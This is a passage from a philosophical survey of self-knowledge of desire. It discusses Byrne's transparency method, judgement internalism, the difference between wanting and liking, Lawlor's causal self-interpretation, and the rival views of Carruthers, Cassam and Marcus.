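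The illusion shows why this reply is not enough. Someone who has measured the lines doesn't believe that they are unequal, so that person has to reason from the premise "The lines look unequal". This could still count as a fact about the lines, since they look unequal to nearly everyone. But the cigarettes in the purse look inviting to Sinclair and revolting to many of his colleagues, so the fact that they look inviting to him is at least partly a fact about him. A person following Byrne's rules reasons from a premise about the world that they accept, and Sinclair does not accept that a cigarette would be good. A defender of appearances must either allow him to start from a premise about his own experience or give up the idea that he reasons from a premise.

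Shimamura also doubts that people always see value in what they want. In an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, someone on a day when everything has gone wrong might want to ruin the little they have achieved, precisely because doing so looks bad and worthless. One could reply that ruining it must look attractive, or the person would not be drawn to it. Shimamura answers that this assumes the point in dispute, that everything people want must look good to them. Webber's treatment of Moran's disgusting activity suggests a better reply, that things can look appealing without looking good. But "appealing" must then mean more than that the person wants the thing, or its looking appealing would not explain the desire.

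### What "desirable" could mean

Byrne might try to avoid all this by using the looser sense of "desirable", in which an option is desirable if there is something to be said for it. According to *Knowing Our Desires*, he denies that people want things in which they see no value, since there is something to be said even for a cup of tea or singing in the shower. A cigarette would calm Sinclair's nerves, so there is something to be said for it too, and the desirability rule would give the right answer.

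If "desirable" means only that there is something to be said for an option, Byrne's treatment of the sofa is undermined. His defeater applies only if what the person intends to do instead is not desirable. But there is something to be said for lying on a sofa, and for nearly anything else a person might intend to do, so the defeater almost never applies. As Ashwell points out in a note, it might not apply to any of the cases it was meant for. The person on the sofa is then a counterexample to the rule again. If "desirable" means desirable all things considered, Sinclair is still a counterexample.

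If Byrne used the weak sense in the rule and a stronger one in the defeater, the rule would generate far too many desires for the defeater to block. Shimamura can't stand the sight of cherry tomatoes but admits they are healthy, and would have to conclude "I want cherry tomatoes" even on an evening with an excellent alternative, when the defeater does not apply. To avoid this, a person would need to know which merits affect their desires. Shimamura sees no obvious way to know this without already knowing what one wants.

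A third reading is more promising. The tedious dinner example showed that Byrne needs separate scales for how good an option is overall and how pleasant or appealing it is. If "desirable" refers to the second scale, Sinclair can judge that a cigarette would be delightful and also that he ought not to have one. The desirability rule then implies that he wants one, and the companion rule doesn't apply. This reading also gives the right results for the wine and the cheesecake, and lying miserably on a sofa still doesn't count as desirable.

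This reading does not suit every desire. A person with a bad toothache may want the tooth out, although nothing about the extraction is pleasant. Byrne could count an option as desirable if it scores highly on either scale, but then the diner would again have to conclude that he wanted to go to the tedious dinner, because it was better overall than a pleasant evening at home. And the mother at the bath wants something that scores badly on both scales.

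### Wanting without liking

Addiction poses a further problem for a rule based on pleasantness, since many smokers say they no longer enjoy smoking. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that wanting a reward and liking it depend on different systems in the brain. They measured liking by filming the faces of rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. They then used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the brain's reward areas. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if nobody had fed them, but they showed as much pleasure as before when given sugar solution.

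Raising dopamine also separates wanting from liking. In 2003, Susana Peciña and colleagues, including Berridge, tested mutant mice with unusually high levels of dopamine. The mice went after a sweet reward more eagerly than ordinary mice but showed no greater signs of liking it. On Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so the sight of a cigarette can trigger an intense want even as the pleasure of smoking stays the same or fades. The distinction between wanting and liking is now well established in research on reward, although scientists still dispute how much of dopamine's role is in wanting and how much is in learning.

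*Knowing Our Desires* treats the distinction between liking and motivation as a threat to Ashwell's own early version of the appearance view. How desirable something looks seems to correspond more closely to how much one likes it than to how motivated one is to get it. Someone might find that a cake looks delicious but feel no inclination to eat it. Ashwell thinks this person would probably know first-hand that they lacked the motivation, and they could not have learned this from how the cake looked.

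The experiments do not test that last claim, since rats can't report what they think they want. Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean a pull that rewards and their cues exert, which can operate without awareness and differs from a considered desire. It is closer to Roche's urges, except that he takes urges to be conscious. The evidence therefore does not show that ordinary desires, like the wish to change jobs, are independent of what people expect to enjoy. But it makes it plausible that a smoker who says "I want one, and I won't even enjoy it" is describing himself correctly, and he can't have learned that he wants a cigarette by judging that it would be pleasant.

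The smoker might have learned that he wants a cigarette from the pull itself. Ashwell argues in *Introspection and the Nature of Desire* that motivation is one of the things people attend to when they introspect their desires, so desires can't consist entirely in appearances of value. In the early paper she had concluded that noticing such a pull means directing some attention inward, and that people who want to know their desires must "keep one eye on" themselves. Sartre's alarm clock example suggests that a pull can also seem to come from outside, as when a packet of cigarettes keeps drawing a smoker's eye. But to reason from this, the smoker has to notice that the packet is drawing *his* eye, which is already a fact about what is moving him.

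## A donor who thinks giving is good, and why judgement and desire might go together

The desirability rule can work even if a few people don't want what they judge desirable, or want what they judge bad, but only if people mostly want what they judge desirable. Byrne thinks they do, but does not explain why. If this match were a coincidence, someone who reasoned from "giving to charity would be good" to "I want to give" would be right only by luck, and so would not know that they want to give.

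Moral philosophers have long disputed whether someone can think that giving to charity is good and have no desire to give. In *Judgment Internalism*, Jussi Suikkanen takes up this dispute and argues that it is no coincidence that judgement and desire go together.

### Must someone who thinks giving is good want to give?

*Judgement internalists* hold that value judgements and desires are necessarily connected, and *externalists* deny it. Suikkanen distinguishes three positions:

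- **Unconditional internalism:** necessarily, anyone who judges something good has at least some desire for it, and not merely as a means to something else.
- **Conditional internalism:** necessarily, anyone who judges something good either has such a desire or is practically irrational, for example through depression or weakness of will.
- **Externalism:** even a rational person who judges something good will desire it only if some further fact about them, which could have been otherwise, links the judgement to a desire.

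Suppose a woman announces that giving to charity is good after all. She could easily give, but has no inclination to. An unconditional internalist says that she doesn't think giving is good. A conditional internalist says that she may think so, but only if she is irrational. An externalist says that she may be both sincere and rational.

Examples like this have not settled the dispute, because each side describes them differently. St Augustine confessed that he stole pears precisely because stealing them was bad. Externalists say he judged stealing bad and had no desire to refrain. Internalists reply that he must have had some desire to refrain, or the forbidden pears would not have tempted him.

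### The argument from self-knowledge

Suikkanen therefore looks for an argument that does not depend on intuitions about cases. He first claims that rational people sometimes know what they want without observing their own behaviour, and usually with better justification than anyone else has. He then claims that they can get this knowledge by using the transparency method. For example, a guest at a hotel breakfast considers how healthy, filling and tasty the fruit, cereal, toast and porridge are. The guest concludes that toast would be best, and so knows that they want toast. Finally, he argues that conditional internalism gives a better explanation than externalism of why this method works, which is a reason to believe conditional internalism.

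According to internalists, rational people necessarily want what they judge good. If so, a rational person who moves from "toast would be good" to "I want toast" will be right. Externalists need another link between judgement and desire. They could appeal to human biology or culture, but Suikkanen complains that they have not said which biological or cultural facts they mean. He concludes that the internalist explanation is the best because it is the only one.

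Externalists could also say that most people have a general desire to bring about good outcomes, so that if they decide giving is good, they will want to give. Suikkanen replies with the example of Daniel, who has this general desire but could easily have lacked it. Without it, he would have kept using the method and formed false beliefs about what he wanted, with no sign that they were false. So even his true beliefs are not safe unless he can check that he has the general desire. He can't check this with the transparency method, because the method's reliability depends on his having that desire. If he had to observe his behaviour first, he would lose his special access to his desires.

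Conditional internalism faces the same difficulty. It allows a depressed person to judge that giving is good without wanting to give, and Daniel could easily have been depressed this week. He might have no warning in that case either. Suikkanen might set this possibility aside because his claim is only about rational people. But then an externalist could set aside the possibility that Daniel lacks the general desire.

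The argument also presupposes that the method works. Any inference to the best explanation has to begin with something to explain, so this is not a fallacy, and Suikkanen says openly that he is relying on a view many philosophers of self-knowledge accept. But the argument can't reassure anyone who doubts the method. Nichols and Stich would say that their monitoring mechanism simply detects the hotel guest's desire for toast, and if they are right, there is nothing here for internalism to explain.

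Even those who accept the method may doubt that internalism explains the breakfast case. Suikkanen defines value judgements as judgements about what is good overall and for its own sake, which excludes judgements about what is good for a particular person or useful as a means. The donor's judgement fits this definition, but the guest's judgement that toast would be the healthiest and most filling option seems to be one he excludes. Conditional internalism also implies that Ashwell is irrational, because she thinks that raising children would be valuable but doesn't want any, and nothing in her example suggests that she is irrational.

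### Interests that shape both judgement and desire

Roche offers an explanation that an externalist could accept. He wants to watch the television series *Severance* tonight, partly because it raises philosophical questions about personal identity. His interest in those questions is also part of why he judges that watching it would be desirable. His judgement and his desire match because they have a common cause, although neither guarantees the other.

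This partly answers Suikkanen's complaint that externalists have no specific explanation. It also suggests why the match between judgement and desire is fairly stable. Roche's judgement and desire would stop matching only if his interest in personal identity kept influencing his judgement but stopped influencing his desire. An exhausting day might have that effect, but most small changes in his life would not.

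Roche also suspects that mismatches get so much attention because they are rare. Nobody writes papers about ordinary matches, such as parents wanting their children to be healthy and judging it desirable that they are. Even a mistaken judgement can match a desire. In one of Roche's examples, Francis doesn't want sexism in hiring to end and doesn't think it desirable that it should. He is wrong about what is desirable, but he would be right about what he wants if he used the method. Roche admits that he has not proved that judgements and desires match often enough. A list of matches can't show how common they are, since a critic could make an equally long list of mismatches, such as tax returns, dental appointments and early nights, which people can judge desirable without wanting.

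A common cause also gives some idea of when to expect a mismatch between judgement and desire. Memories of living through a flood may lead someone both to want to give to flood relief and to judge it good. But someone who judges it good only because they couldn't answer a lecturer's argument may have no desire to give. Judgement and desire can also diverge over time, because people often reuse an old judgement instead of considering the matter again. Roche accepts that the method is most reliable when the judgement is fresh.

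### Desire as a belief about value, or as a representation of reward

The match would need no further explanation if the judgement and the desire were the same state. Some philosophers hold that judging something good is a kind of desire. Others, including Davidson, whose view Fan adopts, hold that a desire is a kind of belief about value. In either case, anyone who judged that giving was good would thereby want to give, and the desirability rule would be as secure as the belief rule.

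This makes the connection too tight, because people sometimes fail to want what they judge good. Baker, in *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, adds an objection from Harry Frankfurt. Parents care more about their own children than about other people's, but they need not believe that their own are more valuable.

David Lewis gave a mathematical argument against a simple version of the view, on which the strength of a desire equals one's confidence that its object is good. In the decision theory Lewis used, supposing that something is true does not change how much one wants it. So if the donor's desire to give is just her confidence that giving is good, supposing that she gives can't change that confidence:

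> P(giving is good, given that she gives) = P(giving is good).

Suppose she is 50% confident that she will give and 50% confident that giving is good, and she treats the two questions as unrelated. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 25%, and the equation holds. Now she learns only that at least one of the two claims is true, which rules out the combination where both are false. Her confidence that giving is good rises to 50/75, or about 67%, but her confidence that giving is good, supposing that she gives, is still 25/50, or 50%. The equation no longer holds, although she has done nothing irrational. A defender could reject this decision theory or deny that the strength of a desire is a degree of confidence.

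Pearce (2016), in *A Pure Representationalist Account of Belief and Desire*, holds that to desire something is to represent it as *rewarding*, which is more basic than believing it has value, and that people learn what they want by attending to how rewarding things seem. Pearce cites evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, tracks reward. Neurons there gradually stop responding to a food as a monkey fills up on it, while neurons in the primary taste cortex keep responding. Monkeys will also work to receive electrical stimulation in the orbitofrontal cortex, but only when they are hungry.

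Pearce can easily explain how smokers know that they want cigarettes they judge bad, because a cigarette can seem rewarding to someone who thinks it harmful. But on this account, the donor's opinion that giving is good would be no guide to whether she wants to give. The experiments support the claim that brains keep track of reward, but not the claim that people learn their desires by consulting that record. Pearce also allows that nothing may really be rewarding, and that rewardingness may be only a "flag" organisms attach to things. A person who attends to the flag is attending to how their own mind represents the world. Pearce concedes that whether to call this transparency may be a matter of terminology.

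### Going by the grounds of the desire

Jordi Fernández's *bypass view* connects judgement and desire more loosely. A person's grounds for a desire may be other desires, urges such as thirst, or value judgements. Fernández holds that the person normally bases the belief that they have the desire on those same grounds. For example, the donor's judgement that giving is good leads her both to want to give and to believe that she wants to. Her belief bypasses the desire because it is based directly on the desire's grounds. It will usually be true if people who have those grounds usually have the desire.

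Cortés Bau objects that this is not a transparency method, because the grounds are in the mind. A traveller who wants to take the bus because she wants to get to the airport must already know that she wants to get to the airport. Urges pose a problem too. Someone who feels uneasy at a party might leave, hide in the bathroom, or try dancing to shake off the feeling, so they can't tell from the unease alone that they want to leave.

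Fernández has a good reply in the donor's case. Someone who sees an apple can believe on that basis that there is an apple in front of them, without thinking about their eyesight. Similarly, the donor can think only about giving, and her judgement can still be the basis of her belief about what she wants. This reply does not help in the party case, where the problem is that the same feeling could lead to several different desires.

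The view also depends on judgement and desire going together, but does not explain why they do. If the donor's judgement led her to believe that she wanted to give, but did not produce the desire, she would be mistaken and might not notice. Suikkanen offers internalism as an explanation of the connection, and Roche's common causes could also explain it.

### When a verdict helps to make itself true

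Baker describes how a belief about one's desires can become more accurate after one forms it. He sometimes stands in a record shop wondering whether he wants a CD more than he wants his fifteen dollars. The strength of a desire seems to depend on how strongly it motivates a person and how intensely they feel it, and these can conflict. Someone might do nothing to clean her office, though she would be delighted to find it clean, and yet walk through the rain for a coffee she will barely enjoy. Baker doubts that there is always a fact about which of two things a person wants more.

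He compares the person's conclusion to a judge's ruling. In an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a law bans vehicles from a park but leaves it unclear whether skateboards count. If a judge rules that they do, police and lawyers will act on the ruling, and it becomes part of the law even if the judge was only trying to report existing law. Likewise, someone who concludes that they want the CD more will plan to buy it, and may use willpower to resist changing their mind. Being disposed to act in these ways is part of wanting the CD more.

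Baker's account applies where the facts leave the strength of a desire unsettled, and it requires the person to be rational enough to act on their conclusion. He does not claim that people can make themselves want anything by believing that they want it. He accepts that a person's conclusion about what they want can be irrational as a belief, because it goes beyond the evidence, although it is useful for making decisions.

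This could help a donor who is torn between giving $100 to flood relief and buying a coat. If she reasons from "giving would be better" to "I want to give more than I want the coat", she may start to act accordingly, and her conclusion may become true. But it would become true in the same way if she had got it from a horoscope, because her accuracy would come from what she did afterwards rather than from considering the merits of flood relief.

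### Asking about pleasure or satisfaction

Others keep the transparency method but change the question. Andreotta (2020), in *Extending the Transparency Method beyond Belief*, thinks Byrne's question is circular, like asking whether a claim is "believable" to find out whether one believes it. Fernández's example of asking whether a party would be fun avoids this problem but doesn't generalise, since nobody decides whether they want to give $100 to disaster relief by asking whether it would be fun.

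Andreotta's own question is "Would doing this bring me pleasure or satisfaction?" He claims that the concept of desire guarantees that anyone who consciously judges that something would bring them pleasure or satisfaction desires it. He supports this with a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed. It is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. Andreotta finds it similarly absurd to say "Going to the karaoke bar would bring me pleasure or satisfaction, but I have no desire to go."

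Cortés Bau replies that the two sentences differ. If someone said swimming would be pleasant but she didn't want to go, a friend could ask why not, and she might explain that she was tired and sad after a rough week. No explanation would make sense of the sentence about the rain. This seems right, and the person on the sofa, who knows a bike ride would cheer him up, could say much the same about cycling.

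The word "satisfaction" causes a further problem. Andreotta says that James, who wants to take an uncomfortable bus to the karaoke bar, would judge that taking it would bring him pleasure or satisfaction. The ride won't be pleasant, so the satisfaction seems to be getting where he wants to go. If "satisfaction" means a feeling, the question does not suit every desire. If it means getting what one wants, James must already know what he wants in order to answer.

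### Asking what one will do

Shimamura's question is whether one will do something regardless of the evidence, and it does not depend on judgement and desire matching. Shimamura holds that when the donor answers "I will give" without predicting this from evidence, her answer is her motivation, described from her own point of view. By contrast, people can answer a question about value without using the ability to desire. Internalism does not change this, because judging something desirable and desiring it are different abilities that coincide only in ideally rational people.

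The hypothetical versions of the question, which cover wants that are outweighed or out of reach, are less reliable. A donor with no money would ask whether she would choose to help the flood victims if the choice were hers. One of Shimamura's own examples shows how such a question can mislead. Ken has an agonising illness that only a million-dollar operation can cure. A friend sincerely tells Ken's wife, "If there was anything I could do for him, I would definitely do it", then learns after hanging up that he has won a million dollars. On reflection, he finds that he has more important things to do with the money. Shimamura accepts that people make such mistakes, and predicts that they will make more of them about their wishes when the hypothetical question is harder to answer reliably. But the friend may have answered by considering what a good friend ought to do. If so, he relied on a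 value judgement after all, and his answer was reliable only to the extent that this judgement matched his motives.

### Limiting the method to desires formed by deliberation

Cortés Bau concludes that none of the proposals by Fernández, Byrne and Andreotta works for desire in general, and that the method should apply to fewer desires. He adopts Matthew Boyle's distinction between *active* self-knowledge, which is knowledge of attitudes people form by deliberating, and *passive* self-knowledge, which is knowledge of states that arise in them without deliberation. On this view, the method covers Clara's choice of pizza at the food stands, but not a desire for pizza that she wakes up with.

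He tentatively suggests that people should conclude that they want something if they judge it desirable after rational deliberation. He also gives a counterexample. Someone who already wants to watch *The Lord of the Rings* deliberates carefully and judges *Star Wars* more desirable, but the deliberation does not affect the earlier desire. To use the rule reliably, this person would need to know in advance which of their desires respond to deliberation. Restricting the method in this way also means giving up Byrne's hope of a single method for all mental states, and Cortés Bau accepts that knowing the remaining desires would probably require something like an inner sense.

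### An agent whose judgements and motives have different origins

These accounts differ most over someone whose judgements and motives developed separately. Suppose a saleswoman learned what is good from her parents, who praised generosity, and what to pursue from years of working on commission. She judges that giving is good but has no inclination to give.

| Account | What it implies about her |
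|---|---|
| Conditional internalism | She is practically irrational, and the desirability rule misleads her |
| Externalism | She may be fully rational, but the desirability rule misleads her |
| Desire as belief about value | She is impossible as described: either she wants to give, or she does not really judge it good |
| Desire as representation of reward | She can know that she does not want to give, because giving does not seem rewarding |
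| Common causes | Her judgements are a poor guide to her desires wherever the two have different causes |
| Bypass view | She may believe that she wants to give because of a judgement that produced no desire |
| Verdicts | Believing that she wants to give will not create the desire, though it could tip the balance if she already had some inclination |
| Pleasure or satisfaction | If she judged that giving would satisfy her, she would want to give, so she must not judge this |
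| What she will do | She gets the right answer if "I will" comes from her motives, but perhaps not if she answers a hypothetical question from her values |
| Active self-knowledge | The method does not apply, because her motives did not come from deliberation |

If she follows the desirability rule, she will sincerely say that she wants to give. Her answer will be good evidence of what she thinks about giving, but not of what she will do with her next commission.

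Her other answers could help decide between some of these accounts. If common causes explain why judgement and desire usually match, she should be more accurate about what she wants in food or music, where the same tastes shape both, than about charity. If conditional internalism is right, her mistakes about what she wants should come with other signs of irrationality, such as breaking her own resolutions. If Baker is right, then when she is torn between two things, her answer about which she wants more should fit her behaviour better after she has had time to act on it.

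## A woman who wonders whether she wants another child

A young mother named Katherine is watching her son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She is startled, and can't tell whether they are an instruction, a question, or the answer to something she has been considering for months. In *Knowing What One Wants*, Krista Lawlor (2009) uses this case to argue that people often find out what they want by inferring it from what goes on in their minds.

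Katherine could go through every consideration for and against, conclude that another child would be desirable, and still not know whether she wants one. Lawlor separates the question of what *to* want from what one *does* want, and someone following the desirability rule uses an answer to the first to settle the second. Ashwell also judged that having children would be valuable but knew that she didn't want any, whereas Katherine doesn't know whether she wants another.

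One might object that Katherine has no desire to discover until she makes up her mind. Lawlor replies that it doesn't seem that way to Katherine, who may feel that she already does or doesn't want another child, and that it matters a great deal which. This feeling could be mistaken, since Baker's CD case suggests that there isn't always a fact about what someone wants more. But Lawlor also mentions people who only realise they wanted something when news leaves them keenly disappointed. Their disappointment is hard to explain if they had no desire until they thought about it.

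### From inner promptings to a desire

Lawlor calls her method *causal self-interpretation*. It starts with *internal promptings*, the sensations, feelings, images and inner speech that a person notices in themselves. As Katherine puts away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms. When an acquaintance announces a pregnancy, she feels something that could be envy.

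She then asks what is causing these promptings ("Why do I keep thinking about this?"), not whether they are reasonable. She tries out an answer, "I think I want another", and notices whether she feels at ease with it or finds herself thinking "No, that's not it." She can also act on it for a while, for example by keeping the baby clothes.

If she doesn't stay convinced of her answer, she can replay the scenes she has been imagining and look for details she missed. She may notice that the child in them is always just like the son she has. In that case, a better explanation of her daydreams is that she wants to have her son all over again.

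This possibility is the best reason to think that Katherine has to infer what she wants. Webber and Ashwell suggested that people learn what they want from how appealing things look, but a newborn would look appealing to her on either explanation. She could imagine a second child who was nothing like the first and see whether the idea still appealed to her. But to think of that test, she needs some idea of what might be causing the appeal, so she is already reasoning as Lawlor describes.

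Lawlor gives two signs that someone has identified a desire correctly. The desire explains their recent thoughts and images, and ascribing it to themselves changes their later ones. Katherine's pangs of envy might stop, and she might start wondering how to arrange to have another child instead of whether she wants one. Neither sign is conclusive. Some people cling to the first answer they think of because not knowing makes them anxious. The second sign is especially weak if Baker is right that concluding that one wants something can help make it true, because Katherine might begin to look forward to a baby only as a result of concluding that she wants one.

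The method also works only if desires produce the right images. Lawlor speculates that they do because attention is limited, and a desire that causes vivid, absorbing images is more likely to be acted on. Dread can fill a person's mind with images too, so Katherine has to explain her reactions as well as the images, including why she enjoys lingering over the thought of waking at night to feed a baby.

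### Reading one's own mind as one reads other people's

Lawlor thinks causal self-interpretation is one of many ways to learn what one wants. Peter Carruthers, in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, holds that people know almost all their attitudes by interpretation. He thinks they use the same "mindreading" faculty for their own minds as for other people's, and that it works only from what they perceive, feel or imagine, including their inner speech. On this view, Katherine hears "have another" in her head much as she might hear her sister say it, and has to work out what attitude is behind it. Carruthers's main evidence comes from experiments in which people misreport their own attitudes.

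People seldom notice that they are interpreting their inner speech. Carruthers explains this partly by an assumption built into the faculty, that anyone who thinks they are in a mental state is in it, so the first interpretation goes unchecked. He also points out that the concepts that produced a piece of inner speech are still active when the person interprets it, which usually removes any ambiguity. In the same way, someone who has been discussing money takes "bank" to mean a financial institution. Katherine must be an exception, since she wonders what her own words meant.

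In a comment on Carruthers's essay, Georges Rey objects that inner evidence is often too limited to show which mental state a person is in. He describes lying awake when an argument with a neighbour comes to mind. The image would fit resentment, guilt, shame or irritation, yet he knows which he feels. Rey concludes that mental states carry internal tags, as ".doc" marks a file as a Word document. Carruthers replies that people can hear fear or hope in a friend's voice on the telephone, and that someone lying awake has further cues, such as slight changes in their facial muscles. He adds that nobody knows how accurate people are about such passing thoughts. Rey's proposal makes Katherine's uncertainty harder to explain, since she should have been able to tell what she wanted from the tag on her desire. Rey would probably say that she hasn't attended to the tag.

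Quassim Cassam defends a broader view, *inferentialism*, in his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014). In the chapter *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, he argues that people could know their attitudes in only three ways, by inference, by inner observation or on no basis, and he rejects the last two. This argument doesn't favor Lawlor's method over Byrne's, because following Byrne's rules is also inference. Cassam accepts that the transparency method is a kind of inference, but thinks people rarely use it to learn what they want. He says it would be odd for Katherine to ask whether she *ought rationally* to want another child. That counts against Moran's version more than Byrne's, since it would not be odd for her to ask whether having another child would be nice.

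Lawlor and Cassam disagree about how people know their simple desires. Lawlor finds it plausible that someone with flu knows that they want to feel better simply because they want it. Cassam thinks they infer this quickly and unconsciously. He gives the example of a diner who orders champagne and realises, on saying the words, that they wanted a vodka martini. He argues that some desires are easier to know than others, but only as a matter of degree, so it would be natural for people to know them all in the same way. But tasks that differ only in degree can still require different methods. People can see at a glance that there are three cups on a table, but they have to count thirty.

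### What becomes of privileged and peculiar access

None of these philosophers thinks people are infallible about what they want. Lawlor says people's interpretations of themselves can be wrong. Carruthers denies that people have an authority about their own attitudes that others can't normally challenge. Winokur (2022) lists Carruthers and Cassam among those who deny both privileged and peculiar access. But Carruthers considers it an open empirical question whether people are *more likely* to be right about themselves than about others, which is all Byrne means by privileged access.

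Cassam accepts a limited form of peculiar access. He imagines that Katherine's best friend, Melissa, also wonders whether Katherine wants another child. Melissa has to go by what Katherine says and does, while Katherine can also go by her own feelings and daydreams. Both make an inference from the evidence they have, and Katherine can share hers by describing it. Carruthers takes a similar view. On both accounts, a person has peculiar access to the evidence but no peculiar way of reasoning from it.

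This seems right for Katherine. If she told Melissa everything she had noticed, Melissa might well be the better judge. It is less plausible for Byrne's office worker Jim, who wants a cup of tea. He doesn't seem to have evidence that a colleague could assess as well as he can.

Moran would object that if Katherine learns of her desire from evidence, she is estranged from it. Cassam replies that finding the desire in her dreams and feelings could make it seem more her own. He contrasts her with a childless woman who has never wanted children but persuades herself that she ought to have one. Any desire this woman's reasoning produced might feel alien to her because it came from an argument and didn't fit her sense of who she is.

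### How Katherine knows what she feels

Katherine can't infer anything from her envy unless she knows she feels it. Lawlor's method therefore seems to explain one piece of self-knowledge by relying on another.

One reply is that people know their promptings without inference. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, allows that people can introspect perceptions and mental images, but not attitudes. This stops the regress, but anyone who wants to keep Byrne's economy must explain how people introspect images without an inner scanner. Byrne might say that they use the transparency method, which, as Conlan and colleagues note, he extends to sensation, emotion, imagination and thought. If he is right, Katherine could know what she is imagining by attending to the imagined newborn, and Lawlor's inference would start from what she had learned by Byrne's method. This answer is more promising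 for images than for emotions. Max knows that he is afraid of a spider he judges harmless, and Katherine could similarly feel envy without judging her acquaintance's life enviable.

Cassam prefers to say that Katherine interprets her promptings too. In the chapter *Knowing Your Evidence*, he argues that a yearning for another child has no distinctive feel by which she could recognise it, so she has to take into account that she has recently been thinking about having one. Even if she says "I want another one" to herself while folding clothes, she knows only from the context that she means a child. In *What Asymmetry?* (2015), he distinguishes two ways in which knowledge can be inferential: the person reached the belief by inference, or their justification for it comes from their justification for other beliefs. He thinks Katherine's knowledge of her feelings is inferential in both ways.

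This risks being circular, since Katherine interprets her feelings using other knowledge of her own mind. Cassam compares the process to solving simultaneous equations, in which each unknown helps determine the others. He thinks the circle is harmless as long as she doesn't need to know already that she has a particular attitude or feeling to find out that she has it.

That condition is harder to meet than Cassam suggests. Someone who yearns for another child wants one, so if Katherine already knows that her feeling is a yearning for another child, she has nothing left to infer. Envy of a pregnant acquaintance comes close to wanting what the acquaintance has. To avoid circularity, Katherine must start from descriptions of her evidence that don't presuppose the desire, such as a pang at the news or a memory she keeps returning to. Lawlor's example mostly fits this, since Katherine notes only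 an emotion that *could* be envy. But evidence described this way is compatible with more explanations.

Jordi Fernández raises a related problem in another comment on Carruthers's essay. People could treat their inner speech as a sign of what they believe only if they had checked that the two usually match, and they would need some other way of knowing their beliefs to check this. Carruthers replies that nobody carries out such a check before learning what *other* people believe from what they say, and that interpretation gives knowledge if it is generally reliable. Byrne can hardly object to this reply, since he defends his own rules in a similar way.

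### A diner who doesn't know what to order

In *Knowing what You Want*, Eric Marcus begins with a hungry diner who thinks everything on the menu looks amazing. The diner cares only about which dish will satisfy them, and looks more closely at the menu to find out what they want. This might seem to be the transparency method, since the diner is thinking about food.

Marcus denies that it is. The menu gives the diner meals to imagine, and the diner learns what they want from their response to imagining them. He means "want" in the sense tied to the prospect of pleasure, which covers choosing a career or a home as well as a meal. To want to eat ice cream, in this sense, is to imagine eating it with pleasure. That pleasure is a "shadow" of the pleasure the person expects from eating it. They don't have to infer that they want ice cream, because the pleasure already presents ice cream as the thing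 to pursue.

He supports this with three versions of a story about a woman called Issa. In the first, her roommate Rudy tells her that she wants ice cream, because she is always happy when she eats it and regrets eating anything else. In the second, she is listless and supposes, from past experience, that ice cream might help. In the third, she wakes at night craving it and goes to the freezer. Marcus says that she knows her desire from the "inside" only in the third story. He thinks no inference could put her in that position, so he rejects both Lawlor's account and Byrne's, and calls transparency "a dead end" for desire.

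The stories don't quite support this conclusion. Issa has a craving only in the third story, so the stories differ in what she feels as well as in how she knows it. She could learn by inference that she has a craving without the inference producing it. Marcus also needs to explain how she gets from the craving to the *belief* that she wants ice cream, since a dog may look forward to its dinner without any beliefs about what it wants.

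Marcus's view of mistakes about desire weakens people's authority about what they want. If someone longs for an affair with a film star, has one and is miserable, Marcus thinks the most accurate thing for them to say is "I thought I wanted it, but I really didn't", because what people really want is what would actually please them. This explains why mistakes about desire are so common, since people are often wrong about how they will respond to something even when they are right about what it will be like. But it also means that Rudy, who remembers what Issa has enjoyed, could know better than she does what she really wants. The view also doesn't fit the smoker who says that he wants a cigarette and won't enjoy it.

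Marcus does find a use for causal self-interpretation. He compares it to a ladder that can lead Katherine back to her desire, which she no longer needs once she can feel the desire for herself. But if she takes pleasure in imagining a newborn, she may still need to work out whether the pleasure is in having another child or in having her son's infancy back.

### Using more than one method

Lawlor thinks people learn what they want by more than one method. One might therefore combine the accounts, so that Jim uses the transparency method to learn that he wants tea, while Katherine infers what she wants from her promptings.

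Judgement is a better guide to desires that come from judgement, as Cortés Bau also held, and these can be simple or hard. Marcus's examples suggest that we should therefore distinguish desires by whether they come from judgement, rather than by how simple they are. He imagines using a ruler to divide the breakfast bacon equally between his children, and he knows that he wants to do this because he judges that it is fair. Issa's craving for ice cream is at least as simple, but she doesn't reach it by judging that ice cream is worth having.

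Carruthers argues that anyone who thinks people use two methods must say when they use each. The obvious answer is that they try the transparency method first and look for other evidence only if it fails, but the method can fail without seeming to. If Katherine judges that another child would be desirable, she will conclude by the desirability rule that she wants one. She will doubt this only if she has some sign that it is wrong, such as a feeling that she can't settle on that answer. She must therefore be sensitive to her promptings even while she is thinking about the merits of having a child. Jim may be too, in which case he trusts his answer about tea partly because he feels no resistance to it.

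Rey replies to Carruthers that nobody needs a general theory of when people attend to one kind of evidence and when to another. This reply is enough to show that people *could* use two methods, but not which one they used on a given occasion. One way to find out would be to test what misleads them. Suppose someone falsely told a diner, "You kept glancing at the sushi on the menu." This should make the diner more inclined to say they want sushi if they were inferring their desire from evidence about themselves, but not if they were thinking only about the food.

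The two methods might also be stages of one process. Carruthers thinks "outward-looking" accounts are partly right about belief. On his account, if someone is asked whether they believe there are clowns on Jupiter, they consider whether there are any and say they don't believe it, but they know what they believe only after interpreting their own answer. Jim might similarly think about tea, find himself saying "I'd love some" in his head, and take the words at face value. Katherine can't do this because she doesn't know what "have another" means. On this view, people have to do more interpreting when their inner speech is less clear.

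Byrne's argument from unification is weaker if people use more than one method to know what they want. Someone could then lose the ability to interpret their promptings and still know that they wanted tea. No such case is known, but that doesn't refute the combined view, because the loss could go unnoticed, as Roche suggested. The person might just look like one of the people Lawlor describes, who cling to the first answer they think of.

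A defender of the combined view can't also use the unification argument to show that people know their simple desires by the transparency method. If people can use different methods to learn that they want tea and that they want a child, they can also use different methods to learn what they believe and what they want. Unification also doesn't favour Byrne over his rivals Carruthers and Cassam, who offer a broadly unified account too, in which people interpret evidence about themselves. The defender needs separate evidence that Jim learns what he wants by thinking about the tea.

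## Experiments in which people give reasons for their preferences

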